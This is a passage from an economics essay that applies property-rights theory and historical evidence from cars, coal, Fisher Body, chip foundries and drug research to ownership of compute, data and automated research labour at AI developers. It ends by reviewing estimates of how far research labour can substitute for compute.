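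*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, finds a similar effect across a whole labour market. Human expertise is in fixed supply, so people who have it can charge for its scarcity, but firms can copy AI expertise for the cost of computing. In the paper's illustrative economy of fourteen people, the arrival of AI about as capable as the average person cuts specialists' pay from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' pay from 2.41 to 1.30. Everyone stays employed because teams that combine people with different strengths can still outperform the AI.

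The theory is concerned with these shares because they affect what people do beforehand. Let *V* be the value of the project, *r* the researchers' outside offer, and *f* what the firm can make without them. The researchers' share is then

(*V* + *r* − *f*)/2.

If the researchers developed a method that raised *V* by 10, they would receive 5 of the increase. If the method also made them more attractive to other employers and raised *r* by 6, they would receive 8. But if *r* does not change and the firm trains its software on records of their work, *f* may also rise by 10, and they would gain nothing. Researchers in that position have little reason to share their best ideas with software that learns from them. Hart and Moore leave profit-sharing agreements out of their model, but in practice shares in the company could restore some of the incentive.

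### Software that the firm owns, rents or gets for free

A firm may depend on research software that someone else owns. To illustrate the effect, we ignore the remaining human researchers and assume that research by people alone has become too slow to be a serious alternative. The firm makes 90 with the software and 20 without it.

| Who owns the software | Rent the firm pays | What the firm keeps |
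|---|---|---|
| The firm itself | None | 90 |
| One rival, which loses nothing by renting it out | 35 | 55 |
| One rival, which would lose 30 in its own business | 50 | 40 |
| One rival, which would lose 80 in its own business | No deal | 20 |
| Two rivals with equally good software | Close to 0 | Close to 90 |
| Nobody, because the weights are open | None | 90 at first |

In the second row, the software adds 70 and the two sides split it. In the third, the rival must first recover the 30 it loses by strengthening a competitor, which leaves 40 to split. Once that loss exceeds 70, the firm cannot afford a rent that would make the deal worthwhile for the rival. A rival that competes with the firm across its whole business is therefore much more likely to refuse than one that only sells software.

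When a second developer can supply research software, neither can keep newcomers out simply by refusing to rent, because the other can still rent to them. Each therefore has a reason to undercut the other, although both would be better off if neither rented. Newcomers' access to automated research labour may depend less on any one developer's generosity than on whether at least two developers have systems of similar quality and don't coordinate.

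Even when an agent is cheap to rent, its owner keeps many decisions. *Delegation Rights* (2026) extends the idea of residual control from physical assets to a user's right to let an AI agent operate an account, where the control is over how an interface may be used. The same reasoning applies to research agents. Where the contract doesn't specify, the provider decides when to retire a version and which uses to forbid. A firm that tailors its experiments to one agent is therefore exposed to hold-up, which gives it less reason to tailor them.

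Open weights remove this risk, but the bargaining is then over computers. Suppose the firm rents its machines and would make 20 without them. If it alone has good research software, the next best user of the machines might offer only 20. The gain from a deal is then 90 − 20 − 20 = 50, which, split evenly, leaves the firm and the owner of the machines with 45 each. If everyone has the software, another firm might offer 60 for the same machines. The gain shrinks to 10, so the owner gets 65 and the firm gets 25. More firms can do the research, but they bid against one another for compute. Their products will also compete, so the project may soon be worth less than 90.

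### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's case for central ownership

The bargaining example is about who gets paid. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) address a separate question in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, using property-rights theory to argue that AI also makes it efficient for one owner to control more assets. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could collect the knowledge needed to run an economy, because so much of it is local, short-lived or hard to put into words. In workshop slides, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) state the principle behind their answer, which is that an organisation should keep knowledge and decisions in the same place. Hayek took that to mean moving decisions to the people with the knowledge, but AI may make it possible to move the knowledge to the decision-makers instead.

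Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. First, the parties agree who will own the cafés. Next, each party invests in ways that a contract cannot specify. For example, a manager might study her neighbourhood's tastes. Finally, they produce and divide the proceeds according to the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds when the parties join one at a time, taken over all possible orders. The managers cannot work with each other unless headquarters takes part.

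The result depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ (at least 1), measures how much more an investment yields when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy, α (between 0 and 1), is the fraction of the return from working with headquarters that a manager could still get by running her café alone.

Call that return *R*, meaning the return on a little more investment by a manager who works with headquarters and one café. With three parties there are six possible orders of joining. In one of the six, the manager joins just after headquarters and before the other manager. In three of the six she joins before headquarters and has only what she owns. Apart from a term that is the same under both arrangements, her incentive to invest is therefore

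λ*R*/6 if headquarters owns both cafés, and *R*/6 + α*R*/2 if each manager owns her own.

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés. Central ownership is therefore certain to be better if the managers invest more under it too, and multiplying both expressions by 6/*R* shows when that happens:

λ > 1 + 3α.

λ must exceed 1.6 if a manager could get a fifth of the return on her own, and 2.5 if she could get half. Central ownership can still be better at lower values of λ when headquarters' own investment matters a great deal.

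Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's idea of local knowledge. Suppose a café is useless without what its manager knows, and she cannot pass this knowledge on. When headquarters works with only one manager, owning the second café no longer adds anything, because the second manager's knowledge is missing, so the coordination gain disappears from that part of the bargain. Headquarters has the same incentive to invest whoever owns the cafés, but each manager invests more if she owns hers, so local ownership is better.

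If AI can record the knowledge and make it transferable, headquarters can acquire it along with the café, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. The paper's example is a shopkeeper who knows which customers love peppermint ice cream. Walmart's head office can now learn this kind of thing from sales data.

A further version covers the limits of attention. Let there be *N* local units, of which headquarters can process only *K* at once. Central ownership is then certain to be better if

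λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With ten units and α at 0.2, the threshold is about 2.5 if headquarters can handle five of them and about 1.2 if it can handle all ten. AI that reads and reasons faster raises *K*, so smaller gains from coordination are enough to justify central ownership.

Most of the supporting evidence comes from older information technology. In the 1980s, the Mrs. Fields Cookies chain used software at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers raised their share of sales from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. These cases fit the theory, but retailing changed in many other ways over those decades, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

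### Goldfarb's reply

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, accepts that AI can move knowledge but questions which way it will move. A franchise's head office also has tacit knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions already follow a manual. If AI gives a restaurant owner the forecasting and stock control that once required a large company, she may no longer need the franchise. He also cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation task. Platforms such as Shopify already supply small sellers with shared tools and leave the business decisions to them.

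Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that knowledge can flow outwards, but expect central ownership to keep its advantage where units depend heavily on one another. Goldfarb objects that they give no specific reason why powerful AI would spread more slowly than the internet or mobile phones did. His own argument depends on wide access, and he thinks several competing models and a good supply of open ones would encourage it.

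Both sides write about the economy in general, and their main examples are cafés, shops and restaurants, so applying their arguments to AI developers is an inference. The developer's leadership would correspond to headquarters, and its research teams, or small laboratories it might buy, would correspond to the local managers. Logs of how researchers choose and debug experiments would transfer their knowledge to the leadership. Renting out an agent trained on those logs would make some of that knowledge available to anyone who could pay. Whether the knowledge spreads would then be partly the developer's business decision. A developer that gains more by keeping its best system than by selling it has the reason for slow diffusion that Goldfarb finds missing.

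The values of λ and α would also differ from those of a café chain, though nobody has measured either for AI research. Research teams that share a codebase and learn from each other's failed experiments probably gain a lot from joint direction, which means a high λ. A team that could leave, rent computers and download a capable open model would have a high α.

The AI company Thinking Machines agrees with Hayek about the nature of productive knowledge, describing it as "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately" by the people who acquired it at work (*Wall Street Journal* report, quoted by the blogger DBx, 2026). If this remains true of the judgement behind good research, central ownership of the logs will achieve less than the model implies.

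The model also does not predict how many developers there will be. It shows when a single headquarters should own more, but it does not include a competing one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list greater industry concentration among their predictions, but their equations are equally consistent with ten highly centralised developers or two.

### When each input would be the integrating asset

Hart and Moore's results can help identify the integrating asset. They imply that an asset should generally belong to the party whose investments matter most, or to someone without whom the asset adds nothing. Assets that are useless apart should have one owner, and unrelated assets should have separate owners. Hart and Moore did not apply these rules to AI, so what follows is again inference.

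An input can be scarce without being the integrating asset. The owner of scarce computers can get rich by charging high rents without ever owning a model. Hart and Moore point out that a firm can get a share of another's profits by contract, and needs to buy the other firm only if it wants control. We can therefore infer from a chip shortage who will be well paid, but not which firms will own others.

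**Compute** would be the integrating asset if good research software were widely available, few companies could supply the machines, and the suppliers' own investments were hard to specify in a contract. A company that redesigns its chips and data centres alongside its models makes such investments. It needs to change both together, and would be less likely to try if a developer could veto the changes. If the machines are standard, however, the supplier can rent them out, and many developers could survive by renting, though perhaps with thin profits.

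Mergers among cloud companies would make the developers that rent from them worse off. Hart and Moore show that when two competing trading partners merge, the firm that deals with them has less reason to invest, because it can no longer play one off against the other. By the same logic, a merger of two cloud companies could discourage developers from investing even if no developer changed owners.

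Developers might also own compute jointly. Hart and Moore consider an oil pipeline that serves several refineries. If the refineries' investments matter and the pipeline operator's do not, the refineries should own the pipeline together, with votes that reflect the importance of their investments. Owners of real pipelines have made similar arrangements. A jointly owned data centre could keep several developers in business, but unlike the pipeline in Hart and Moore's model, it can fill up, and one developer's experiments would then delay everyone else's. The co-owners would also be competing to build the best AI model, so they would have reason to fight over every allocation.

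**Data** has a closer precedent in Grossman and Hart's study of insurance, where the asset in dispute is the client list. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65 percent of premiums in property and casualty insurance but only about 12 percent in life insurance. Grossman and Hart attribute the gap to the effort needed to keep a client. Car insurance comes up for renewal often, and customers may leave if a claim goes badly, so the agent's continuing work matters and the agent should own the list. Whole-life customers seldom switch, whatever the agent does.

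Records of research work should also belong to whoever makes them valuable. At a frontier developer that is mostly the company, which runs the experiments and decides what to record. These records could become the integrating asset if they improved research agents far more than public material did and rivals could not produce a substitute. One reason to expect a lasting advantage is Hadfield and Koh's argument that AI agents keep improving with more data beyond the point at which people would stop learning from it, whereas additional data helps ordinary prediction less and less. The advantage would be much weaker if agents could learn as much by running new experiments, since a rival could then use compute to make up for the records it lacked.

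Records from outside AI, such as a hospital group's files and a manufacturer's maintenance logs, are less likely to play this role because they are largely unrelated to each other. The rule about unrelated assets suggests that separate owners should keep them and license them to developers. These owners could charge a good price without needing to control a developer.

Automated research labour would be the integrating asset if one developer's system were clearly better than anything rivals could rent or download, and if improving it depended on that developer's own judgement. Research software is useless without computers, which have plenty of other uses. The software's owner therefore has more to lose from a dispute than the computers' owner does, and more reason to buy or build data centres than the computers' owner has to buy the software.

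A developer that ought to own its compute may not be able to afford it. Hart and Moore assume that whoever should own an asset can pay for it, and they name limited wealth as a gap in their analysis. The gap matters here because data centres are so expensive. The developer may have to settle for a long contract, or sell part of itself to the company that owns the machines.

A better AI researcher also does not, by itself, justify a larger laboratory. Imas and colleagues separate competence, which raises output per worker, from coordination, which determines how well a firm works as it grows. In their numerical example, the most productive size for a firm is

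1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1,

where *c* is the average coordination ability of its workers, human or artificial. Competence does not appear in the formula. At a *c* of 0.75 the best size is 6 workers, and at 0.95 it is 34. Above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, and a big enough market ends up with one giant AI firm. The paper takes current systems to be well short of that point. It cites a September 2026 interview in which Noam Brown of OpenAI credited coordination among agents with less than 10 percent of recent frontier breakthroughs, and single agents working for long periods with the rest. The model also lets every firm rent the same AI at the same price. A developer that kept a better system to itself could outgrow its rivals sooner than the formula implies.

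The developer's advantage then depends on whether it can keep the system to itself. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* criticises property-rights theory for assuming that owners can enforce their residual rights perfectly. That is a reasonable approximation for a printing press, which only one printer can use at a time, but a poor one for a model, which a thief can copy without removing the original and a customer can partly reproduce through distillation. If a developer's secrets leak within a few months, Teece's point about easily copied innovations applies, and the owners of compute again have the stronger position.

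## What earlier industries show about integration and long contracts

Transaction costs rarely appear in a company's accounts, so economists test the theory indirectly. Most compare many purchases within one industry, rate how specific each is, and check whether the more specific ones take place inside a firm or under a long contract. The best-known tests are about cars and coal. None of this work covers AI developers, so applying it to them is inference.

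### Which parts carmakers made themselves

In 1976, Ford and General Motors (GM) made some of their parts and bought the rest. In *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry*, Monteverde and Teece (1982) examined 133 of these parts, counting a part as in-house if the carmaker produced at least 80 percent of it. They reasoned that a supplier's engineers pick up unpatented know-how as they develop a part, and that a carmaker loses this know-how if it changes supplier. They therefore measured specificity by the engineering effort that went into developing each part, which a carmaker's design engineer rated on a ten-point scale. A second engineer's ratings had a correlation of 0.8 with the first's.

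The more engineering effort a part had taken, the more likely the car company was to make it in-house. The companies also tended to make parts that fitted only their own cars. But engineering effort is an imperfect measure of specificity, because a part that takes a lot of engineering is probably complicated, and complicated parts are hard to describe in a contract no matter who has the know-how.

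Scott Masten, James Meehan and Edward Snyder later rated how much each of 118 parts from Ford, GM and Chrysler depended on specialised know-how, specialised equipment and nearby factories. Only know-how clearly made in-house production more likely. Specialised equipment causes less trouble because a carmaker can own the tools and leave them in the supplier's factory. In *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000), Coase recalled that businessmen had described this solution to him in 1932, which made him doubt that specialised assets often lead to vertical integration.

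These results suggest that research labour gives AI companies a stronger reason to integrate than compute does. A developer can own accelerators housed in another company's building, but it is harder to separate a research team from what its members have learned about one codebase.

The same three economists also studied 74 components of a naval shipbuilding project and estimated what it cost the yard to manage the work it did itself. The yard kept more of the work when its workers' skills were specific to the job, mainly because such work was cheaper to manage internally rather than because it was more expensive to buy. If AI agents make management cheaper, companies could therefore bring research in-house even where hold-up is not a serious danger.

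Ownership also affects how a product improves. Novak and Stern found that outsourced systems in luxury cars performed better at first, partly because carmakers could choose the leading suppliers, but in-house systems improved more over the life of a car model. A newcomer that rents the best available research agent may likewise start well and then improve more slowly than a developer that learns from running its own.

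Changes in the car industry in the 1980s are harder for the theory to explain. As American carmakers began to copy the Japanese just-in-time system, in which parts arrive shortly before they are needed, they bought more of their parts from outside firms, using fewer suppliers and longer contracts. The theory would predict more vertical integration, because the new system tied suppliers more closely to their customers. In Susan Helper's surveys of American suppliers, the share of contracts lasting more than three years rose from 4 percent in 1984 to 40 percent in 1989. Suppliers also began to share detailed quality-control records, and with little stock in the factory, defects showed up quickly. Good monitoring apparently made it safer to depend on an outside firm. If developers could check rented research agents as closely, they might not need to own them.

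### Coal mines and power plants

Some American power plants stand at the mouth of a coal mine and have boilers designed for its coal. Neither the mine nor the plant would be worth much without the other. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, studied 277 coal contracts to find out whether this dependence leads to longer commitments. He measured it in three ways: whether the plant stood beside the mine, which region the coal came from, since boilers are designed for particular types of coal, and how much coal was delivered each year, since a mine that sells a great deal to one plant would struggle to replace that buyer.

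Joskow found strong support for the theory, with buyers and sellers making longer commitments where their investments were more specific to each other. His earlier work found that mine-mouth plants were much more likely than other plants to share an owner with the mine that supplied them, and some of the contracts between separate owners ran for more than fifty years. Contracts this long still leave gaps. According to *Contract Renegotiation and Rent Re-distribution*, they usually set a minimum quantity and a formula for adjusting the price, and let the parties reopen the terms at regular intervals.

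This correlation does not prove that specificity causes long contracts, because a utility that wants a secure supply for decades may choose both to sign a long contract and to build beside a mine. *Regulation and Contract Design* (Kacker, 2016) addressed this problem by using the Clean Air Act Amendment of 1990, which made some utilities less dependent on particular coal. It compared how contracts changed for utilities affected by the law and for those that were not, and found wide support for the theory. The average coal contract also became shorter, from around 14 years in the early 1980s to 8 in the 1990s, as spot markets gave both sides more alternatives.

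Long contracts also depend on the buyer's confidence that it will still want the product. Under a "take-or-pay" contract, the buyer pays for a minimum quantity whether or not it takes delivery. In 2021, an economist told S&P Global that coal power plants were avoiding such contracts because they were running less and might close early. He feared a downward spiral in which mines lost customers and could no longer spread their costs over enough coal.

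A data centre with its own power supply, built for one developer, resembles a mine-mouth plant. Going by the coal evidence, its owner will want either a very long contract or a share in the developer's business, and contracts will get shorter if many developers can use the same site. But a developer that expects better algorithms to reduce its need for compute will hesitate to commit to fifteen years of payments. Joskow's results also do not show how dependent on each other companies must be before they merge instead of signing contracts, so we cannot use them to predict when a long-term supplier of compute would become the owner of a developer.

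### The dispute over Fisher Body

For decades, economists' standard example of hold-up was GM's purchase of Fisher Body, its supplier of car bodies. In Klein, Crawford and Alchian's 1978 account, GM agreed in 1919 to buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years, as closed metal bodies were replacing open wooden ones. This protected Fisher's investment in specialised presses, but it also kept GM from going elsewhere if Fisher charged too much. The contract therefore set the price at cost plus 17.6 percent, with no allowance for interest on capital.

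Demand for closed cars then grew quickly. In this account, Fisher exploited the formula by using too much labour and refusing to build its plants next to GM's. Every extra $100 of wages or freight would have brought Fisher $17.60 of profit, while machines that saved labour would have brought it less. By 1924 GM found the relationship intolerable, and in 1926 it bought Fisher.

Coase went back to the records and rejected almost all of this. GM had owned 60 percent of Fisher since 1919 and bought only the remaining 40 percent in 1926. Fisher's new plants stood near GM's, in Flint, Lansing, St. Louis and elsewhere. The two companies did discuss who should pay for them, but GM often paid, and Fred Fisher, the eldest of the brothers who ran the company, himself suggested putting some of them on GM's land. He also sat on GM's executive committee from 1922, and his brother Lawrence became head of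 Cadillac in 1925. GM is unlikely to have promoted men who were cheating it. Coase also found no evidence of deliberately inefficient production, which would have damaged Fisher's business with other carmakers too.

According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Ben Klein's Reply to Coase*, Klein believed in 2007 that the newest evidence had confirmed his view. Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, accepts that every new plant Fisher built between 1922 and 1924 was next to a GM plant, but argues that Fisher could still have held GM up by threatening not to build there and then negotiating better terms. This kind of hold-up moves money from one firm to the other without wasting much. Roider (2006), in *Fisher Body revisited*, supports part of Klein's case with a property-rights model in which growth in demand for closed bodies makes it worthwhile for GM to take over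 Fisher.

Coase has a much stronger case on the facts. Klein's narrower claim may be true, but it is hard to tell a threat not to invest from ordinary bargaining over who should pay for a factory. Roider's model shows that rising demand could have led to a takeover, not that Fisher behaved badly. *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (Organizations and Markets, 2006) suggests that the story may have lasted so long because economists like illustrative examples more than they admit.

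The companies did have one serious dispute about location. In late 1925, GM wanted to close Fisher's Detroit plant and build a new one beside GM's factory in Flint. The Fishers wanted to expand in Detroit, probably because it was cheaper to supply their other customers from there. The two firms could disagree without either one cheating, because they had different interests in a decision that their contract did not settle. The merger gave GM the right to make that decision, and it built the Flint plant and closed the Detroit one.

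The 1919 agreement also shows that a majority shareholding does not guarantee control. GM held 60 percent of Fisher's shares but had only half the directors and two of the seven seats on the committee that ran Fisher's operations. For five years, GM's shares were held in a trust that needed the agreement of Fisher's own trustees to vote them. GM accepted these terms because it needed the Fisher brothers as well as their factories. A cloud company that buys a large stake in an AI developer could have similarly limited control if the researchers matter more than the computing hardware.

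Even with full ownership, GM could not safely depend on the brothers. According to *The holdup game* (Brooks, 2016), they threatened to leave GM together in 1934, eight years after the merger, and William du Pont called this "almost a hold up". A developer that owned the software doing its research would not face the danger of its researchers leaving together.

GM had a different arrangement with A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee company that made its car frames. GM was the main customer, much of the equipment was useful only for GM's cars, and the frames had to travel hundreds of miles. Yet the two firms worked together harmoniously for decades without merging. Coase concluded that a long contract usually works well enough even when assets are specific to one customer, because a supplier that exploits one customer risks losing future business. This restraint is weaker if an AI developer expects one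 breakthrough to put it so far ahead that it will no longer need its partners.

### Why chip design separated from manufacture

Early chip companies mostly designed and made their own chips, because designers needed to know how a particular factory made them. In 1980, Carver Mead and Lynn Conway published a textbook that reduced much of this knowledge to simple design rules, such as how wide wires must be and how far apart. A designer who followed the rules could send a file to a factory without knowing much about its process. Software could check the file against the rules, and test circuits could show whether the factory had made the chips correctly.

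TSMC, founded in Taiwan in 1987, built its business on making chips that other firms designed. It promised not to sell chips of its own, so customers could show it their designs without helping a competitor. A company such as Nvidia could then enter the industry without a factory. The case fits the broader history in *The vanishing hand* (Langlois, 2003), which argues that large firms became less vertically integrated as markets grew and the institutions supporting them improved.

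Separating chip design from manufacturing made it much easier to start a design company, but it did not keep manufacturing competitive. A leading-edge factory costs well over ten billion dollars, and the manufacturer has to spend heavily on research before it can produce anything. Production experience then raises the share of chips that work. TSMC could spread these costs over orders from many designers, a volume few companies could match with their own chips alone. AMD spun off its factories in 2009, and their new owner, GlobalFoundries, stopped developing the most advanced processes in 2018 because of the expense.

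Design rules also never made factories fully interchangeable, because each advanced process has its own. Moving a finished design to another manufacturer can take many months. The rules keep changing until a new process is ready, so the largest customers work closely with the factory's engineers during that time.

If standard software let any research agent run experiments on any large cluster, many small AI companies could do research without owning computers. But cluster ownership might become more concentrated, because the same few owners could serve all of these companies. The chip industry suggests that an industry can become less vertically integrated while fewer companies control its expensive stage. The same could happen with models if many companies rented their research agents from two or three developers that could afford to train them.

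### Contract research in drug development

Drug companies buy a great deal of research from contract research organisations, which make compounds, test them for toxicity and run clinical trials. Research therefore does not always have to take place inside the firm that uses it.

Clinical trials are unusually easy to outsource because a protocol specifies in advance which patients to recruit, what to measure and how to analyse the results. Regulators require detailed records, which the customer can also inspect. A patent usually protects the customer when it shares the drug molecule, and the contractor does not normally sell medicines itself.

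Drug companies are more careful with work they cannot specify as well. In a 2004 study of clinical trials, Pierre Azoulay found that companies tended to outsource projects that mainly produced data and keep those that produced new knowledge in-house. When a large company wants an early discovery from a small biotechnology firm, it often pays in stages as the work succeeds, or buys the firm.

AI developers could divide their research in a similar way. An experiment with fixed code, a fixed budget and an agreed measure of success resembles a clinical trial, so a developer could pay an outside firm's agents to run it. Deciding which of a thousand possible experiments should get the compute is closer to early drug discovery. But the market for AI research is likely to be thinner than the market for drug research, because training methods are harder to protect than molecules.

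### How AI differs from these industries

**Speed of change.** Coal contracts could run for decades because a boiler and a seam of coal changed slowly. AI research changes much faster, and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up suggests the gap is growing. A long contract may therefore fix terms for equipment that soon becomes outdated. Rapid change also makes ownership harder to interpret. Langlois (1988) argued that explanations of vertical integration in such periods should allow for disequilibrium and the effects of past choices. A developer may build its own tools because no supplier can make them yet, and continue out of habit after good suppliers appear. The integration visible in 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to which arrangement will last.

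The car and shipbuilding studies found that specialised human know-how was the strongest reason to bring work in-house. The owner of a research agent can copy it and supply the same know-how to several customers at once, which could make research easier to buy than the older studies imply. But a customer that loses access to an agent loses every copy on the same day, whereas a carmaker that fell out with a supplier could try to hire some of its engineers.

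The tests on car parts and coal probably understate an AI developer's reasons to own its inputs, because they did not measure the danger of trading with a rival. A. O. Smith did not sell cars and TSMC does not sell its own chips, so neither gained when a customer lost ground. Google, by contrast, rents computing power to Anthropic while training competing models. A developer that rents out research agents may also be helping a rival to catch up.

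Fisher Body is the closest of these cases to the AI industry in this respect. Before their first contract with GM, the Fisher brothers worried that the big carmakers would start making their own bodies. Around 1913 they set up an engine company as a first step towards building cars, and made truck engines to hide the plan. In 1919 they still insisted on employment contracts that would free them after five years to enter the car business if the partnership failed. GM took over Fisher Body, but never bought a frame supplier with which it stayed on good terms for decades.

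## Estimates of how far AI labour can replace research compute

In the car and shipbuilding studies, people's know-how gave firms a stronger reason to integrate than machines did. Automated AI research could reverse this, because it makes skilled labour plentiful while the chips for testing new ideas stay scarce. A lot depends on whether a developer short of compute can compensate with more research labour.

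Economists measure how easily labour can replace compute with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, σ is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm increases its compute per worker. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 0, the firm needs them in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* summarises the argument that labour and compute are complements: machine learning is an empirical field, so researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, and experiments take compute. But researchers with more time can choose better experiments, or learn the same thing from smaller ones. Forethought thinks labour can replace compute more easily in AI research than in the industries economists have usually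 studied.

If compute and labour are complements, automating research helps the developers with the most compute, and a small company cannot catch up by renting AI researchers. If they are substitutes, cheap research labour reduces the advantage of owning a large cluster.

### A production function for AI research

The first attempt to estimate σ for frontier developers came from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They assume that the quality of a developer's algorithms, *A*, improves at the rate

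θ × *A*^φ × *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ.

Here *K* is research compute, *L* is research labour and *F* is the research effort they produce together. The exponent φ describes whether past progress makes the next improvement easier or harder to find, λ (at most 1) allows for people duplicating each other's work, and θ sets the scale. Research effort has a constant elasticity of substitution:

*F*(*K*, *L*) = (γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

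where γ is the weight on compute. Doubling both inputs doubles *F*. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ).

If σ is below 1, compute caps research effort. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to 2*KL*/(*K* + *L*), which stays below 2*K* no matter how much labour the developer adds. Whitfill and Wu asked whether AI that fully replaced human researchers could set off explosive progress without new chips. If σ is below 1, it could do so only if φ is above 1. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could also have set off the explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

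### What a tenfold lead in compute is worth

The same formula can show how automation might change the gap between two developers. Suppose a leader has 10 units of research compute, a follower has 1, and the formula weights compute and labour equally.

| Research labour | Leader's research output as a multiple of the follower's, σ = 0.5 | The same, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit each | 1.8 | 4.3 |
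| 100 units each | 9.2 | 1.4 |
| 100 for the leader, 10 for the follower | 10 | 10 |

When σ is 0.5 and each firm has 1 unit of labour, the leader has more compute than its staff can use well, so it produces only 1.8 units of research to the follower's 1. With 100 units of labour each, the leader produces 18.2 and the follower 1.98. Both are then close to the ceilings of 20 and 2 set by their compute, so the gap in research is nearly as wide as the gap in compute.

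When σ is 2, the same change has the opposite effect. The leader's output rises from 4.3 to 43.3, but the follower's rises from 1 to 30.3, because labour can do most of what compute did. A hundred units of labour is a reasonable amount to consider, since *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans.

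Abundant labour makes an extra unit of compute more productive in both cases, but the cases differ in how much the research depends on compute. If every unit of an input is valued at what the last unit added, compute's share of the follower's research is 50 percent before the increase in labour. Afterwards, it is 99 percent if σ is 0.5 and 9 percent if σ is 2.

In the table's last row, each firm runs its AI researchers on its own chips, so the leader has ten times as much labour as well as ten times as much compute, and it produces ten times as much research whatever σ is. A follower can avoid this disadvantage by renting agents that run in someone else's data centre, if a rival will rent them out at a price it can afford. It can also build agents that need only a tenth as much compute as the leader's, which would again give both firms 100 units of labour. This would cut the leader's research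 advantage from 10 times to 1.4 times if σ is 2, but only to 9.2 times if σ is 0.5.

σ affects how well automated research labour can compete with compute as the integrating asset. If σ is low, even much better research software does little for a developer without chips, so the owner of the chips has the stronger bargaining position. By Hart and Moore's reasoning, though, a strong bargaining position can lead to high rents without leading to ownership.

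These multiples also overstate the difference in speed if more research effort leads to more duplicated work. With λ at 0.5, ten times the effort would improve algorithms only about 3.2 times as fast.

### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that AI did none of the research in those years and that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do. The formula then implies

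ln(*K*/*H*) = σ ln(*w*/*r*) + a constant,

where *H* is the number of human staff, *w* is their pay and *r* is the price of compute. In this baseline version, σ came out at 2.58. Compute per employee rose by about 2.6 percent for every 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute, which makes the two strong substitutes.

But a given amount of compute buys less useful research as models grow, if researchers have to test their ideas at close to full size. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it can pay for:

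*E* = *x* × *K*/*T*.

*T* is the compute that goes into training a frontier model, and *x* measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small tests. A developer with 200 units of research compute and a frontier model that takes 100 units to train can run two full-size experiments. If tests at a thousandth of the size are just as informative, it can run 2,000. The estimating equation becomes

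ln(*K*/*H*) = σ ln(*w*/*r*) + (1 − σ) ln *T* + a constant.

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two versions differ because compute became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. If computing power became ten times cheaper while frontier training runs became a hundred times larger, each operation would cost a tenth as much, but a full-size experiment would cost ten times as much. Over the period of the study, wages changed far less than either price, and compute took up a growing share of spending.

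If σ were 1, each input's share of spending would stay the same whatever happened to prices. If a firm spends a growing share on an input as it gets cheaper, the firm must be using it in place of other inputs, so the baseline version finds that the inputs are substitutes. If the share grows as the input gets more expensive, the firm must have trouble doing without it, so the second version finds that they are complements. Both versions cover the same purchases and differ only in what they assume the developers were buying.

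Whitfill and Wu do not settle on either version. The baseline uses somewhat better data. But if it were correct, adding the size of frontier training runs to the equation should not have changed the estimate of σ, and the estimate changed completely. This favours the second version, unless both are wrong.

### How weak the data are

The largest problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They took a ratio from a news report, which said OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. An error in the ratio would do little harm if it were always the same size, because it would only change the constant. But if the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong.

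The problem is worse for the second version, because if research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier experiments a developer can run never changes, even though this number is meant to be one of the inputs under study. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which partly explains why the equation accounts for 98 percent of the variation in the data.

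The other figures are rough too. The headcounts include staff who do no research. Many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips some companies were using. They tested how much their results depend on such choices:

| Data or method | σ, baseline version | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
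| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate outside changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The baseline version is less robust than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they describe the results of their robustness tests as qualitatively similar. Calculating compute prices differently moves σ from well above 1 to slightly below it. The estimate for the years since 2020 has a standard error of 0.67, so it also cannot rule out a value of 1. The second version gives steadier results, but they all rely on a fixed ratio of research to training compute.

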